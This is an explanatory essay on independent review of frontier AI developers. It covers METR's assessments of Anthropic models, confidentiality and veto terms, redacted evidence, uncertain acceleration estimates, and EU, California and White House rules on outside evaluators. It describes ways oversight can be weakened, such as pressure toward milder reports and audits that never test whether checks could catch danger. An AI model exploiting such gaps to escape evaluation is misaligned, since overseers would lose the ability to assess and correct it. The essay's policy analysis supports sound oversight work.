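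Money is the easiest of these to deal with. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it received free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data. Several large developers have also given METR access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering, so a dispute with one of them could affect more than a single review. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but anyone who studies unreleased models depends on the developer for access.

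Confidentiality agreements give the developer more direct control. METR's 2025 review went through Anthropic's publication process under a mutual confidentiality agreement, which METR thought was reasonable given how sensitive the material was. The two informally agreed that Anthropic would check for leaks and not judge METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

For the review of Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic could also veto publication, but it didn't. METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, which did not affect any major conclusion. METR explained that the two organizations were still piloting the process and that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. METR could say publicly throughout that the review was taking place, so people might have noticed if the result had never appeared.

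A veto can affect a review even if nobody uses it. A reviewer who knows that a harsh report could be blocked has a reason to write a milder one, and readers can't tell whether this happened. METR's record suggests that it was willing to be critical. In May it published its view that Anthropic's Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But readers shouldn't have to judge how willing a reviewer is to be critical in order to know how much to trust a review.

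### When the evidence is redacted

Redaction can leave readers with little evidence for a report's conclusions. In METR's first two reviews, the redactions were small. Anthropic removed five passages from its report on Opus 4.6, and METR checked both the passages and the reasons for removing them. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property. METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic redacted the fifth for public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's own security. No outside reviewer could have made these small corrections without reading the redacted text.

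In the autumn assessment, by contrast, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

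These terms were better than a veto because readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. But they still can't check how METR interpreted the missing evidence. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain about how to combine it.

The published part shows how much interpretation can matter. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores to be rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said one possible explanation for this gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If so, some of the apparent acceleration came from underestimating the older models. To check this, an outsider would probably need to rerun those models or see how Anthropic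 had tested them.

A report with no redactions can also leave out important evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 case about automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A reviewer therefore needs a list of all the evidence that a conclusion depends on, as well as any redacted text.

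### What laws and pledges require

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. How much the code affects test design depends on what counts as "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. An evaluator with access to a helpful-only model, the developer's scaffold and the transcripts could check nearly every choice that could lower a score, while one who could only send prompts to the finished product for a few days would learn very little.

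California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage the risks from using models internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is much easier to prove that a company broke a promise to make at least ten attempts per task than a promise to test "as appropriate".

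The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as part of keeping that pledge, though they give less access than Altman had separately promised. A company could perhaps also keep the pledge by hiring an auditor to confirm that staff had followed its internal procedures. Such an auditor might find that the company had run every planned test correctly, but never ask whether the tests could have detected the danger.

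On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards would cover test design if they required developers to set thresholds before testing, keep every transcript and let the auditor choose which runs to examine.
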